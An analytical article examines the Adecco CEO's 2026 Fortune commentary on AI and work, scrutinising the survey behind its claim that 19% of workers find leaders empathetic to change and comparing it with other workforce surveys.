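# Adecco's 2026 data on AI, hiring and how workers see their leaders

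## What Adecco's chief executive published and what Adecco sells

The Adecco Group, based in Zurich, is one of the world's largest staffing companies. It finds temporary and permanent workers for other companies, and also sells training, career advice and engineering services. On 19 November 2026, its chief executive, Denis Machuel, published an article in the American business magazine Fortune about how employers are bringing AI into work. He draws mostly on Adecco's own figures, especially an online survey of 40,500 workers in 36 countries. Fortune's author page for him, *Denis Machuel*, lists the article under Commentary, meaning opinion.

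The first sentence of Machuel's *Adecco CEO* (2026) does not support its headline, "Only 19% of workers think their bosses get AI's toll". The sentence reports that 19% of workers call their leaders "empathetic to the effects of change". It does not mention AI, and change at work can also mean a merger, a new manager or a move to another office. Empathy is also different from understanding, since a manager can know exactly how a new system will affect staff without feeling anything about it, or be kind without knowing the effects. Magazine editors often write the headlines, so the mistake may not be Machuel's.

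### The argument of the article

Machuel writes that the debate on AI has moved from what it could do, to whether it would replace workers on a massive scale, to which organisations can turn it into lasting productivity. He doubts that more software will do it. He thinks the gain comes from redesigning work (which tasks a job contains, and who or what carries them out), together with skills, governance and the way a company operates. His central demand is therefore that AI should happen "with people and not to people", which he calls "the leadership test of this generation". This test is wider than the 19% figure, because a sympathetic leader could still fail it by leaving workers out of the redesign.

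He next argues that AI is reshaping work without erasing it. Employment rates in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are near record highs, and AI has so far affected tasks more than whole jobs. He concedes that entry-level hiring in AI-exposed office work is under real pressure, particularly in software and customer service. He cites Adecco placement data that show a small fall in such hiring and a large rise in demand for highly skilled staff.

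A placement is a temporary or permanent job filled through a staffing company. Entry-level jobs are those open to people with little or no experience. A job is AI-exposed when current AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. For example, the job of a clerk who answers written enquiries all day is exposed, while a roofer's job mostly is not. The clerk's job counts as exposed whether the clerk ends up answering more enquiries or only the difficult ones, or the employer stops hiring new clerks, so exposure does not mean that the job will disappear.

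This part of the article closely tracks a white paper that Adecco commissioned from Altermind, an advisory firm, and published in July. The announcement, Adecco Group's *AI is redesigning work* (2026), puts the OECD employment rate at 72.1% and unemployment at 4.9%, and cites a June 2026 analysis in which AI-exposed jobs kept a stable share of American employment. These are good reasons to doubt that work in general is collapsing, but they are much weaker evidence about beginners, who are such a small part of any workforce that their hiring could fall a long way before a national employment rate moved. Adecco itself says the change is greatest in entry-level and routine knowledge work. The announcement also carelessly gives two different figures for the share of American firms with AI in their core workflows "at scale", 18% near the top and fewer than one in ten further down.

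Machuel supports his case for redesign by arguing that steam power, electricity and computing raised productivity only once businesses had rebuilt their workflows, jobs and management around them. That seems a fair reason to expect little from AI tools added to an unchanged office. But it does not establish that businesses should redesign work "with people", since an owner can rearrange a factory around electric motors without consulting its workers. The case for involving workers therefore has to rest on Adecco's surveys.

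Machuel calls the practice he recommends "hybrid workforce orchestration", where the hybrid workforce consists of people and AI agents. An AI agent carries out a task of several steps with little supervision, whereas a chatbot answers one request at a time. An agent might contact a job applicant, ask the screening questions, record the answers and book an interview. Machuel defines orchestration as continually designing and coordinating work so that people and agents each contribute where they create the most value. This means managers decide which tasks go to people and which to software, and decide again as the software improves. He also cites a World Economic Forum estimate that 59 of every 100 workers will need training by 2030. Employers could train 29 of them in their present roles and move 19 into other work, and 11 risk being left behind.

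The last step of the argument is that workers' lack of readiness now holds companies back. Machuel writes that three quarters of workers use AI at work, yet the share who completed formal training fell by 10 percentage points in a year. Only 21% feel that their concerns about new technology are taken seriously, and few companies explain to staff what AI offers them or involve them in redesigning jobs. Workers who have been trained or have helped with the redesign report being far more comfortable with AI and more willing to adapt. EconoTimes' *The Adecco Group Survey Links Job Redesign to AI Adaptability* (2026) cautions that such comparisons do not establish what caused the difference. Machuel's "three quarters" may also be too loose, because the article gives 74% as the share who use AI agents, up from 64% in 2025, not the share who use AI of any kind. Machuel then turns to what investors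 should measure.

Machuel had already made this case in *The readiness gap*, an article for the Swiss business school IMD, where he argued that companies were spending more on AI while falling behind on preparing their workers. On the consulting firm Bain's podcast, in *Is the Jobpocalypse Real?*, he called the idea of a job apocalypse "an absolute nonsense" and used the line about AI happening with people. In December 2026, Adecco's technology business, Akkodis, again called for redesigning workflows around people and increasingly autonomous technology in *Enterprises are not engineered for the next wave of AI*. The Fortune article is best read as one statement of a settled company position, with new survey numbers.

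The podcast includes a figure that few outsiders could have supplied. Adecco helps people who have lost their jobs find new ones, and it asks them why they were laid off. Only 1.4% of those in layoff plans said that AI had replaced them. Machuel says this differs from what chief executives announce because investors would rather hear about AI than about an ordinary cut in staff. He may well be right, but laid-off workers do not always know why they were laid off, and a survey of them cannot count the people whom a company never hired.

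### How Adecco earns its money

In temporary staffing, which Adecco calls flexible placement, the client pays the staffing company for the hours a worker puts in. The staffing company pays the worker's wages and social contributions out of that sum and keeps the rest. For a permanent placement, the client pays a fee when it hires the candidate, who goes straight onto the client's payroll. Revenue therefore overstates the size of the temporary staffing business, because most of the money passes through to the workers. Adecco Group's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of €23.1 billion, gross profit of €4.4 billion, and a profit of about €690 million after running costs but before interest, tax, amortisation and one-off items.

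Gross profit is the better measure of which services Adecco depends on. Temporary staffing brought in 54% of it in 2025 and permanent placement 12%. Outsourcing, consulting and related services made up 22%, career transition 8% and training 4%.

The group runs three businesses. The largest, also called Adecco, does general staffing and had revenue of €18.5 billion. Akkodis, with revenue of €3.3 billion, supplies engineering and IT consultants and builds digital systems for clients. LHH, with revenue of €1.3 billion, recruits professionals and executives and owns the coaching platform Ezra and the technology school General Assembly. It also leads the market in career transition, which means helping people find work after a layoff. The group therefore sells to both companies that are hiring and companies that are laying people off.

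Adecco also sells what the Fortune article recommends. Machuel states in the article that the company provides training, upskilling and redeployment services. Adecco Group is blunter in its annual report to shareholders, where it presents the spread of AI as a source of higher demand for its "role redesign and re-skilling services". The group's website places hybrid workforce orchestration "at the heart" of how it helps clients. Adecco and the American software maker Salesforce also set up a company, now called r.Potential, to help employers plan their workforces and divide tasks between people and AI agents. Recruiter covered the launch in *The Adecco Group, Salesforce launch firm where humans work alongside AI agents* (2025).

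Altermind's July white paper sets out four futures for the labour market, from one in which AI creates jobs and steady reskilling to one in which highly autonomous machines replace workers on a large scale. In the announcement, Adecco Group names the same "central opportunity" in all four, which is to support organisations in redesigning and orchestrating work. Adecco sells this kind of support, so a reader may reasonably discount advice that is the same in every scenario.

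Training is only a small part of Adecco's business, though. Adecco Group's *Q4 & Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reports that training revenue fell 10% in 2025 on an organic basis, which excludes currency effects, acquisitions and disposals. Career transition grew 5%. Two thirds of gross profit comes from placing people in jobs, so Adecco has a larger commercial stake in the reassuring half of Machuel's argument, that there will still be jobs to fill. He has been frank about the danger AI poses to the company. On the Bain podcast, he said r.Potential came out of a "kill-the-company" workshop, which he opened by suggesting that AI might destroy Adecco and that Adecco had better own whatever did so.

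Adecco has a commercial interest in this subject, but it also has an unusually good view of hiring. It has more than 100,000 clients and works in some 60 countries. In 2025 it had about 441,000 people in temporary jobs on an average day, not counting its joint ventures, and it placed about 155,000 in permanent ones. It sees employers' requests as they arrive, and it deals with workers when they start a job and when they leave it. It cannot see the hiring that employers do themselves. It is probably sensible to check how Adecco obtained each figure and use those that hold up.

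### Adecco's position in November 2026

Business was improving when the article appeared. A week earlier, Adecco had reported third-quarter revenue of €6.0 billion, up 3.7% on an organic basis adjusted for working days, and net income of €113 million, up from €89 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Adecco Group Net Income Rises 27%* (2026). The staffing business grew 4.7% despite a 4% fall in France, LHH grew 1%, and Akkodis was flat. Permanent placement had returned to growth after shrinking in 2025. The shares rose almost 16% at their highest point on the day of the results, according to trend.at's *Adecco sieht Lichtblicke auf Markt für Arbeitsvermittlung* (2026), an Austrian news agency report.

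Adecco also announced that it would save a further €75 million a year by the third quarter of 2027 by restructuring and grouping related services. From 1 January 2027 it plans to organise itself into Workforce Solutions, Talent Transformation Solutions and Technology Solutions, and to move LHH's professional recruitment into Workforce Solutions. It says the change is meant to simplify the organisation and improve coordination.

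Adecco is itself a heavy user of AI agents. Adecco (2026) announced in June that its agents had held 1.2 million interactions with candidates in ten countries, including 250,000 completed interviews for 50,000 jobs. The agents pre-screen applicants, maintain pools of candidates, support recruiters and help with onboarding. One of them contacts temporary workers within days of the end of an assignment, asks how it went and builds a profile of jobs that might suit them next. About half of all interactions take place outside normal working hours. Adecco says the agents have helped halve the time it takes to deliver a worker and raise the share of vacancies it fills above 80%, though it claims this only for its "lead markets", not for all ten countries.

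In March, Adecco Group (2026) confirmed a target for AI agents to power more than half of the staffing business's revenue by the end of the year. Machuel told Bain that Adecco counts revenue towards the target if agents take part in the process that generates it. If an agent makes the first call to candidates and a recruiter does everything after that, the revenue still counts, so the percentage measures how widely Adecco has installed agents, not how much of the work they do.

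Machuel offers this rollout as an example of AI done with people. In *Adecco-CEO* (2026), an interview with the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche, he described going through the recruiting process with recruiters and deciding at each step whether a person or an agent should do it. He said that candidates can refuse to talk to an agent and that he does not expect automation to reduce Adecco's staff. On the podcast he acknowledged that not every recruiter could take part, and he guessed that about a third of employees had resisted. All of this is the chief executive's own account, and recruiters' accounts would be better evidence of how involved they were.

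### Where the article's numbers come from

The numbers in the Fortune article come from several kinds of evidence, which Machuel does not always distinguish. He combines answers from workers and executives under the phrase "our latest research", although Adecco Group surveyed the executives separately for *Global study finds widening gap between AI ambition and workforce readiness* (2026). The figure of 39% appears twice, once for workers and once for executives, with a different meaning each time.

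| Number in the article | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| 19% call their leaders empathetic to the effects of change | Worker survey: opinions of 40,500 workers, June and July 2026 |
| 21% feel their concerns about new technology are taken seriously; 39% feel their manager supports them to adapt | Worker survey: opinions |
| Three quarters use AI at work; training completion down 10 percentage points | Worker survey: workers' own reports, compared with the 2025 survey |
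| Trained workers 51 percentage points more likely to feel comfortable with AI; 96% against 29% willing to adapt | Worker survey: comparison of groups that may differ in other ways |
| 36% explain how AI creates opportunity; 39% involve workers in job redesign | Executive survey: 2,000 senior executives in 13 countries, published May 2026 |
| Entry-level placements in AI-exposed work down 2.2%; demand for highly skilled office staff up 28% | Adecco's placement data: 23 markets, nine months |
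| OECD employment near record highs | Official statistics |
| 59 of every 100 workers will need training by 2030 | Estimate by the World Economic Forum, 2025 |

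## What the 19% figure measures

The 19% comes from the seventh edition of Global Workforce of the Future, Adecco's yearly worker survey. Its 40,500 respondents, from 21 industries, answered online in their local languages in June and July 2026, EconoTimes reported on the day Machuel's article appeared. The sample does not represent all workers. According to Europa Press' *El uso de agentes de IA en el trabajo en España* (2026), a Spanish news agency report, Adecco concentrated on professional, administrative, managerial and analytical jobs, which make up 80% of the sample.

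The 2024 edition, Adecco Group's *Working through change*, describes its method much more fully and is a useful guide to the kind of people Adecco surveys. It covered 35,000 workers in 27 countries, with a questionnaire that took about 20 minutes. Adecco set quotas for age and gender in each country, which are target numbers of respondents in groups such as women aged 25 to 34. These quotas keep the sample in line with the population on age and gender, but not on occupation, education or rank.

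On those points the 2024 sample differed greatly from the workforce. Office workers made up 84% of it and people with a university degree 66%. About 38% had found their current job through a staffing agency, while agency workers are only a few per cent of the workforce in most countries. The 19 industry categories account for the whole sample, but none covers education, public administration, construction, farming or hospitality. The 2026 survey has 21 industries, so it may include one or two of these.

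Three fifths of the 2024 respondents supervised others, and 2,011 described themselves as chief executives, presidents or similar. If the 2026 sample has a similar make-up, more than half of the "workers" in the Fortune headline supervise others.

### Empathy, understanding and AI

The headline adds two claims to Machuel's finding about empathy: that leaders understand, and that the subject is AI.

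The national reports word the finding a little differently from Machuel and from each other. Europa Press's Spanish version combines two statements, that the people in charge of the organisation show empathy and that they take into account how changes affect the staff. Cotrim (2026) words it in two ways in *88% dos trabalhadores portugueses já usam agentes de IA*, an article in the Portuguese business newspaper Jornal Económico. The introduction refers to bosses who show empathy about the impact of change on workers' roles, and the body refers to company leaders who show empathy towards the effects of transformation at work.

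The national versions do not mention AI in the finding either. Europa Press does give the headline some support by placing the result among workers' views of leadership and internal communication "around the technological transformation" (in translation). People who have just answered a series of questions about AI will probably think of AI when asked about "change", but the percentage does not show how many respondents did.

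Adecco's closest published result to the claim about understanding is from a 2024 survey, in which 46% of workers, more than twice the 19% figure, agreed that their employer's leadership had "sufficient AI skills and knowledge to understand the risks and opportunities". But that result concerns knowledge of the technology, and a leader who knows AI well may have little idea how it is affecting their staff. So Adecco does not seem to have measured whether leaders understand the harm AI does to their workers, which is what the headline describes.

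The 2024 result also shows that a summary can easily differ from the survey question. In its list of key findings, Adecco Group said that less than half of workers were confident that leaders could understand "the risks of AI adoption at work", but the statement workers rated also covered opportunities. The difference is small, and readers can catch it because the 2024 report prints the statement. Machuel, Europa Press and Cotrim all give the 19% figure without the question behind it.

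### Why the answer options matter

The missing answer options are a bigger problem than the missing wording, because the same 19% could mean very different things depending on the options. Some of Adecco's 2024 questions asked workers how far they agreed with a statement, while others asked them to pick from a list.

Suppose the 2026 survey presented the statement "My leaders are empathetic to the effects of change" and 19% agreed. That would be a poor result for the leaders, because the other 81% could have agreed and did not. It would still be wrong to say that 81% think their leaders lack empathy, since some of them would have chosen a neutral answer or "don't know". The result would be less bad if Adecco had counted only those who "strongly agree", since many others might have chosen "agree".

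Suppose instead that the survey listed qualities, such as decisive, honest, well informed and empathetic, and asked workers which ones described their leaders. A worker who ticked only "honest" and "decisive" has not denied that the leaders are empathetic. If the survey also limited the number of ticks, the percentages would almost inevitably be low. The average share per option equals the average number of ticks per person divided by the number of options, so with twelve options and at most three ticks per person, it cannot exceed 25%.

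Adecco asked this kind of question in 2024. Workers who had saved time by using AI could choose up to three of twelve things on which they now spent more time. On average, 21% chose each option. The most popular was checking the quality of their work, at 29%, followed by doing more creative work, at 28%. Adecco wrote in its summary that "just 28%" of these workers spent the time on more creative work, and used this as evidence that they needed better guidance. Readers could not tell from the summary alone that only one option was more popular.

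The numbers are low enough to suggest that the 19% may also come from a list. When Adecco asked workers in 2024 whether they agreed with favourable statements about their employer, such as that it invests effectively in their skills, the results mostly fell between 46% and 64%. Even the lowest-scoring of these statements, about leaders' AI knowledge, got 22% in the least confident country. Cotrim gives 7% for Portugal on the empathy question. That would be unusually low agreement with a fairly mild statement, but an ordinary score for one item on a list. This inference is not strong, because counting only strong agreement could produce the same numbers.

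Adecco could settle this by publishing the relevant line of its questionnaire. Until it does, the safe reading is that about a fifth of respondents chose to describe their leaders as empathetic, and that an unknown share of the rest would describe them as unempathetic.

### Concerns about technology and support from managers

In the same worker survey, 21% of respondents feel that concerns about new technologies "are taken seriously", and 39% feel that their manager supports them in adapting.

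The 21% is better evidence for the headline than the 19% because it is at least about technology. But workers who have no concerns about new technology, or who have never raised them, have no obvious way to answer the question. If Adecco asked everyone, the remaining 79% include both workers whose employers dismissed their concerns and workers who had none. The wording also doesn't specify who should take the concerns seriously, which could be a line manager, the human resources department or the board.

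The 39% is about twice as high as the other two figures, and it is the only one specifically about the worker's own manager. The empathy result is about "leaders", and Europa Press's wording suggests the people who run the organisation. The headline's "bosses" covers both. A nurse's boss might be the ward manager or the hospital's chief executive, and the nurse may think very differently of them.

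If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them feel that their manager supports them but do not call their leaders empathetic, because 39% feel supported and only 19% call their leaders empathetic. The real share is probably larger, since the two groups are unlikely to overlap completely. One explanation is that workers trust the manager they deal with every day more than the executives who decide on the changes. Another is that support is easier to recognise than empathy, because workers can see that a manager has arranged a training course but have to guess at what the manager feels.

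The answers are also harder to interpret because a temporary worker asked about "leaders" could reasonably have either the staffing company or its client in mind. Many agency workers responded in 2024.

### The margin of error

The result of a survey of some people differs by chance from that of a survey of everyone. If Adecco had drawn its respondents at random, the usual 95% margin of error for a share p of n respondents would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.19 and n = 40,500, this is 1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81/40,500) = 0.0038, or about 0.4 percentage points. In 95 out of 100 random samples of this size, the result would lie within 0.4 points of the true figure.

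| Result | Respondents | Margin of error if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| World: leaders empathetic, 19% | 40,500 | ±0.4 points |
| Spain: leaders empathetic, 14% | 2,089 | ±1.5 points |
| Portugal: leaders empathetic, 7% | 950 | ±1.6 points |
| World: concerns about new technologies taken seriously, 21% | 40,500 | ±0.4 points |
| World: manager supports them to adapt, 39% | 40,500 | ±0.5 points |

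The Spanish result comes from Europa Press and the Portuguese one from Cotrim. Both are well below the world figure, and the gaps are far too wide to be explained by sampling error. So is the gap between the two countries, which is 7 points with a margin of error of about 2.2. The difference between 19% and 21% in the world sample is also larger than chance would explain, but it is too small to matter much.

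But these margins assume that every worker had the same chance of taking part, which is not true of an online survey with quotas. In its 2024 report, Adecco Group called its data "representative with a confidence interval level of 95%", which confuses representativeness with precision. A confidence level describes how much random samples vary and cannot show that a sample resembles the population. If a survey reaches the wrong people, surveying more of them will narrow the margin of error without correcting the result.

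### Errors that a large sample does not remove

Companies that run online surveys usually recruit people who have signed up to answer questionnaires in return for small rewards. These people spend a lot of time online and are comfortable with software, which matters in a survey about technology. The Spanish respondents may be an example. Europa Press reports that 91% of them use AI agents at work, which is very unlikely to be true of Spain's waiters, bricklayers and bus drivers.

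Some people also fill in long questionnaires carelessly, agreeing with everything to finish quickly. This seems to have happened in the 2024 survey, where 13% of respondents, and 37% in one country, agreed with the statement "AI has made me lose my job", although everyone surveyed had a job at the time. Some may have lost one job and found another, but 13% is still hard to reconcile with the 1.4% of people in layoff plans who told Adecco that AI had replaced them, even though the groups and questions differ.

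If the empathy question used an agreement scale, this habit would inflate the 19% figure, and the share of workers who sincerely think their leaders are empathetic would be lower. If workers instead ticked items on a list, the habit would have less effect, since people who want to finish quickly tend to tick fewer boxes.

The bias towards office workers and managers probably affects the 19% figure in the same direction. Adecco's 2024 survey didn't ask about empathy, but it did ask whether workers had regular conversations with their employer about their performance and future opportunities. Among managers, 67% said yes, compared with 48% of experienced non-managers and 41% of entry-level workers. Among office workers, 61% said yes, compared with 43% of manual workers. The published average was 58%, in a sample where about 60% were managers of some kind. If managers had made up 20% of the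 sample and each group had given the same answers, the average would have been about 50%. That 8-point difference comes from the make-up of the sample alone, and is twenty times the margin of sampling error for the 19% figure.

Managers may well take a kinder view of leaders too, because they belong to the leadership or hope to join it. A survey with more cleaners, drivers and shop assistants might therefore have found fewer than 19% who call their leaders empathetic. The direction is a guess, though, because these workers may have seen less of the change the question is about and could have judged their leaders on something else.

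The global figure also depends on how much weight each country gets. In 2024, Adecco surveyed 5,530 people in the United States, 2,030 in India, 2,000 in China and 360 in Slovenia. These samples are far from proportional to the countries' workforces, and Adecco does not appear to have corrected for this. The report calls workers "future-ready" if they agreed with every one of a set of seven statements about being adaptable and using AI. Of the 35,000 respondents, 3,721 (10.6%) did, and Adecco published 11% as the global figure, so it seems to have given each respondent the same weight.

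In India, 35% of respondents belonged to this group, and in China 25%. These two countries have more workers than the other 25 combined, so weighting each country by its workforce would have raised the global figure from 11% to roughly 20%. The 2026 sample has similar imbalances. Spain has about four times as many workers as Portugal but only 2.2 times as many respondents. The 19% may therefore be accurate for Adecco's respondents but far from the true figure for workers in the 36 countries. Without results for the largest countries, nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low.

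Translation could affect comparisons between countries. "Empathetic" is slightly bookish in English, and its equivalents in other languages may sound warmer or more clinical. "Leaders" is a bigger problem. Cotrim uses both "chefias", which can mean bosses at any level, and "responsáveis das empresas", the people in charge of companies. If the Portuguese questionnaire suggested one meaning and the Spanish questionnaire the other, respondents in the two countries answered different questions.

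Survey researchers have also known for decades that respondents in some countries agree readily and choose the ends of an answer scale, while those in others keep to the middle. The 2024 data are consistent with this. In India, 35% of respondents agreed with all seven "future-ready" statements, compared with 4% in Spain, 3% in Portugal and fewer than 2% in Japan. Spain and Portugal were therefore already near the bottom two years before they gave low marks for empathy. Part of this must reflect real differences in how much people use AI and how secure they feel. But a low Portuguese score on almost any positive statement would not be a surprise, and it would be rash to conclude from the 7% that Portuguese bosses are less than half as empathetic as bosses elsewhere.

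Answering habits are a weaker explanation for the gap between Portugal and Spain, because the two countries were about level on the 2024 measure and Spain's empathy score was double Portugal's in 2026. The gap may come from a real difference between employers, from the translation, or from a different mix of jobs in the two samples. The published results are not enough to tell which.

### Whether the figure has changed over time

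Earlier figures would help show whether workers' opinion of their leaders has got worse as AI has spread. A fall from 40% to 19%, for example, would be alarming, but if the figure had been 19% since before ChatGPT, it would have little to do with AI.

Adecco has not published the numbers needed to compare empathy across years. The chapters and country results of the 2024 report contain no question about empathy. Europa Press and Cotrim give 2025 figures beside the 2026 ones for AI training and the use of AI agents, but not for empathy. The closest available evidence of a trend is in LHH's *Humanity at work* (2025), a summary of the 2025 edition by Adecco's career services business, which says that workers' confidence in their leaders' AI literacy was improving. However, workers could think that their leaders are learning more about AI but caring no more about its effects.

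Even if an earlier edition asked the identical question, comparing the results would require care because the survey has added countries. It covered 27 countries in 2024, 31 in 2025 according to Adecco Group, and 36 in 2026. The 2025 fieldwork took place in July and August, and the 2026 fieldwork a month earlier. Adding countries where people agree more or less readily changes the world average even if nobody's opinion has changed. A fair comparison would use only the countries surveyed in both years.

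Some of Adecco's other measures have risen so fast that the increases are hard to believe. Adecco Group's *AI adoption surges* (2025) reports that 37% of workers were "future-ready" in 2025, up from 11% the year before. The share who had completed AI training was 25% in the 2024 report and 77% for 2025, according to the 2026 coverage. Workers did take up AI quickly that year, but a change in the questions, or in which respondents Adecco counted, probably explains much of both increases. The first reliable comparison for empathy could come in 2027, if Adecco repeats the 2026 question and reports the same 36 countries separately from any new ones.

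## How other surveys of workers compare

Gallup, PwC, Edelman and the FranklinCovey Institute have surveyed workers about their leaders. None asked whether leaders are empathetic to the effects of change, so their results cannot confirm or refute Adecco's 19%, but they can show whether that is low for a question of this kind and whether workers are as critical of their leaders on other points.

All four firms have a commercial interest in the answers. Gallup, an American polling company, and PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, sell advice on managing staff through the adoption of AI. Edelman is a public relations firm, and FranklinCovey sells leadership training. Gallup's figures probably deserve the most weight because it recruits its panel by random sampling. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes this method, it then weights the answers to match the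 American adult population on gender, age, race, ethnicity, education and region. However, its figures cover only the United States.

### Trust in leaders

Gallup's *Leadership & Management* (2026) reports that 19% of American employees strongly agree that they trust the leadership of their organisation. Adecco got the same number from a different question, so the match is a coincidence. Gallup's figure counts only the top answer, so a number this low need not mean widespread distrust.

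Most statements about work score low when only strong agreement counts. In 2025, Gallup found that 47% of American employees strongly agreed that they knew what was expected of them at work, 31% that someone encouraged their development, and 28% that their opinions counted. If Adecco also counted only strong agreement, its 19% would be poor but not shocking. Gallup's 28% is also the closest outside comparison for Adecco's finding that 21% feel their concerns about new technology are taken seriously, although Gallup's statement covers opinions on any subject.

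PwC's results are much higher. PwC (2025) surveyed 49,843 workers in 48 countries and regions from 7 July 2025, around the time of Adecco's 2025 survey. Just over half said they trusted senior executives, and half said senior leaders' words matched their actions, according to FM magazine's *Workers generally at ease with tech; about half don’t trust senior leaders*. PwC may have counted weaker agreement than Gallup did. On access to training, at least, PwC's *Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey* (2026) combines the American workers who "moderately" and "strongly" agree.

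In Switzerland, only 15% of Adecco's 1,022 respondents called their leaders empathetic in 2026, according to ICTjournal's *Les agents IA gagnent du terrain dans le monde du travail* (2026). PwC Switzerland's *Findings for Switzerland* reports that 48% of Swiss employees in PwC's 2025 survey did not fully trust top management, so about half may have fully trusted it. Both results can be true, because a worker can trust executives to run the company well without finding them empathetic. ICTjournal's introduction replaces empathy with understanding, as the Fortune headline does.

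Edelman's survey comes closest to Adecco's subject, because it asked about leaders in the context of change at work. *Trust at Work* (Edelman, 2026) covered more than 10,000 employees in ten markets. Three in four had been through at least one major transformation at work in the past year, according to the summary of findings (Edelman, 2026). The introduction of AI was the most common kind, ahead of changes in strategy or culture, layoffs and mergers. Among employees whose experience of these changes was good overall, 82% trusted their chief executive, compared with 49% of those whose experience was bad.

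This does not fit easily with a bleak reading of the 19%. About a third of people who had been through a transformation said the experience was not positive. If these are the same people who had a bad experience, roughly 71% of everyone who had been through a transformation trusted the chief executive (0.68 × 82% + 0.32 × 49%). Trust in "my employer" was also high at 74%, although it had fallen 5 points since August 2024, its first decline since 2021.

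Edelman's results also support the suspicion that Adecco's survey overstates how favorably workers see their leaders, because its sample includes many managers. Among executives, 79% said that management always tells employees the truth, compared with 46% of associates, Edelman's term for everyone below manager. Similarly, 49% of associates had had a bad experience of change, compared with 26% of mid-level employees and 17% of executives.

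### Trust in direct managers

Workers tend to think better of their own manager than of top management. In PwC's Swiss results, 40% did not fully trust their direct manager, compared with 48% for top management. *PwC’s Ireland Hopes and Fears Survey 2026* (2026), based on more than 1,000 workers, found that seven in ten trusted their manager. Adecco's figures, 39% for support from managers and 19% for empathetic leaders, are consistent with this.

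FranklinCovey's findings conflict with this. Only 43% of employees trust their direct leader, and 80% say their managers have been largely "hands-off" about AI, according to People Matters' *Only 43% of employees trust their direct leaders*. The result that sounds most like Adecco's is that teams see just 7% of leaders as striking the right balance between high expectations and genuine care. But a kind manager who asks too little of the team would not count towards that 7%, so it doesn't show how many leaders workers consider caring. The gap between 43% and seven in ten is too large to attribute confidently to Ireland alone, and differences in wording may explain much of it.

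Gallup's result on managers and AI is almost the same as Adecco's 39%. In May 2026, 36% of American employees in organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that their manager supported the team's use of it. But the difference between the two questions matters, because a manager who tells everyone to use AI and ignores their worries supports its use but does little to help people adapt.

Gallup's evidence doesn't fully support its claim that manager support is the "strongest driver" of widespread AI adoption. Employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week, and 8.7 times as likely to strongly agree that AI has transformed work in their organisation. The second ratio may be larger partly because both answers are on the same scale and some people choose "strongly agree" whatever the statement. This should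 affect the first ratio less, because employees were reporting how often they use AI. Managers may also be more supportive in teams where AI was already useful.

In August 2026, 26% of Gallup's respondents said that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. Only 49% said that theirs had adopted AI, so many of the rest work for organisations that have no AI to plan for. But even if every plan came from an organisation that had adopted AI, only about half of the employees in those organisations (26 out of 49) would have heard one. This supports Machuel's complaint about poor communication better than the empathy figure does, because it is easier for workers to say whether they have heard a plan than to judge what a leader feels.

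| Survey | What workers judged | Result | Main difference from Adecco's empathy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, United States | Trust in the organisation's leadership | 19% strongly agree | Trust, with no mention of change |
| FM magazine on PwC, 48 countries, 2025 | Trust in senior executives | Just over half | Trust, with no mention of change |
| Edelman, ten markets, 2026 | Trust in the chief executive after a transformation | 82% after a good experience, 49% after a bad one | Trust, and in one person |
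| People Matters on FranklinCovey | Balance of high expectations and care | 7% of leaders | Two conditions, and the direct leader |
| Gallup, United States, May 2026 | Manager's support for the team's use of AI | 36% strongly agree | Support for the technology, and the direct manager |

None of these questions is similar enough to Adecco's for its result to be compared directly with the 19%. Together, the results suggest that Adecco's finding is among the more negative on how workers see their leaders, and that more workers trust their leaders than the Fortune headline implies.

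### How workers feel about AI

The headline also presents AI's "toll" as a given, but survey results differ on how heavy workers think it is. In PwC's 2025 survey, more workers were curious (50%) or excited (41%) about what AI could do to their roles than were worried (26%) or confused (21%), FM magazine reports. Edelman found that 77% of employees worry about losing their jobs, but that figure covers automation, offshoring, insufficient training and tariffs together, so it does not show how many worry about AI.

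Gallup's measure of employee engagement is broader, based on twelve questions about people's daily experience of work. Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* (2026) reports that 31% of American employees were engaged in the first half of 2026, the same share as in 2025. If AI were making work much worse for most people, engagement should have fallen as AI use spread. But the overall share can stay flat while some workers gain and others lose, and it excludes people who have lost their jobs.

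### How many workers use AI

Adecco found that 74% of workers worldwide use AI agents. The share is 96% in the United States, 93% in Brazil and 91% in Spain, according to Europa Press, and 71% in Switzerland, according to ICTjournal. In other surveys, a smaller share of workers use AI of any kind.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adecco's worker survey, 36 countries, June and July 2026 | Workers who use AI agents | 74% |
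| Adecco's worker survey, United States | Workers who use AI agents | 96% |
| PwC Ireland, 48 countries, 2026 | Workers who used AI at work in the past year | 64% |
| Gallup, United States, August 2026 | Employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, United States, August 2026 | Employees who use AI at least a few times a week | 32% |
| Gallup, United States, August 2026 | Employees who use AI daily | 16% |

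Adecco's figure for the share of American workers who use AI agents is 43 points above Gallup's figure for the share who use any AI. Agents are a kind of AI, so the share who use them cannot be larger than the share who use AI. Gallup asks workers "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role" and offers seven answers from "daily" to "never", according to EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025). Either Adecco reached very different people or its respondents understood the question differently, and probably both.

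The gap between Adecco's and Gallup's figures is partly due to who was surveyed. Gallup surveyed 22,368 employed adults in October and November 2025 and found that 46% used AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* (2026). The share was 69% among leaders, 55% among managers and 40% among employees without a management role. In Adecco's 2024 sample, three fifths of respondents supervised others. With that share of supervisors, Gallup's average would have been 49% if they were all ordinary managers and 57% if they were all leaders, so the difference in rank alone adds between 3 and 11 points.

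Use varies more by industry, ranging from 33% in retail to 64% in finance in the same quarter, according to Gallup. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) reports a still higher figure for technology, 76% in August 2025. Gallup's national figure has since risen from 45% to 53%. If use among technology workers also rose by 8 points, it would now be about 84%, so even a sample of only technology workers would fall 12 points short of Adecco's 96%.

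PwC's 2026 survey found that people who use AI daily are significantly more likely to trust management (*Companies risk losing their most AI-savvy employees while leaving majority behind*, 2026). If Adecco's sample contains unusually many keen users of AI, its respondents probably rate leaders more favourably than the whole workforce would. That makes the 19% more striking, provided that the answer options did not force it down.

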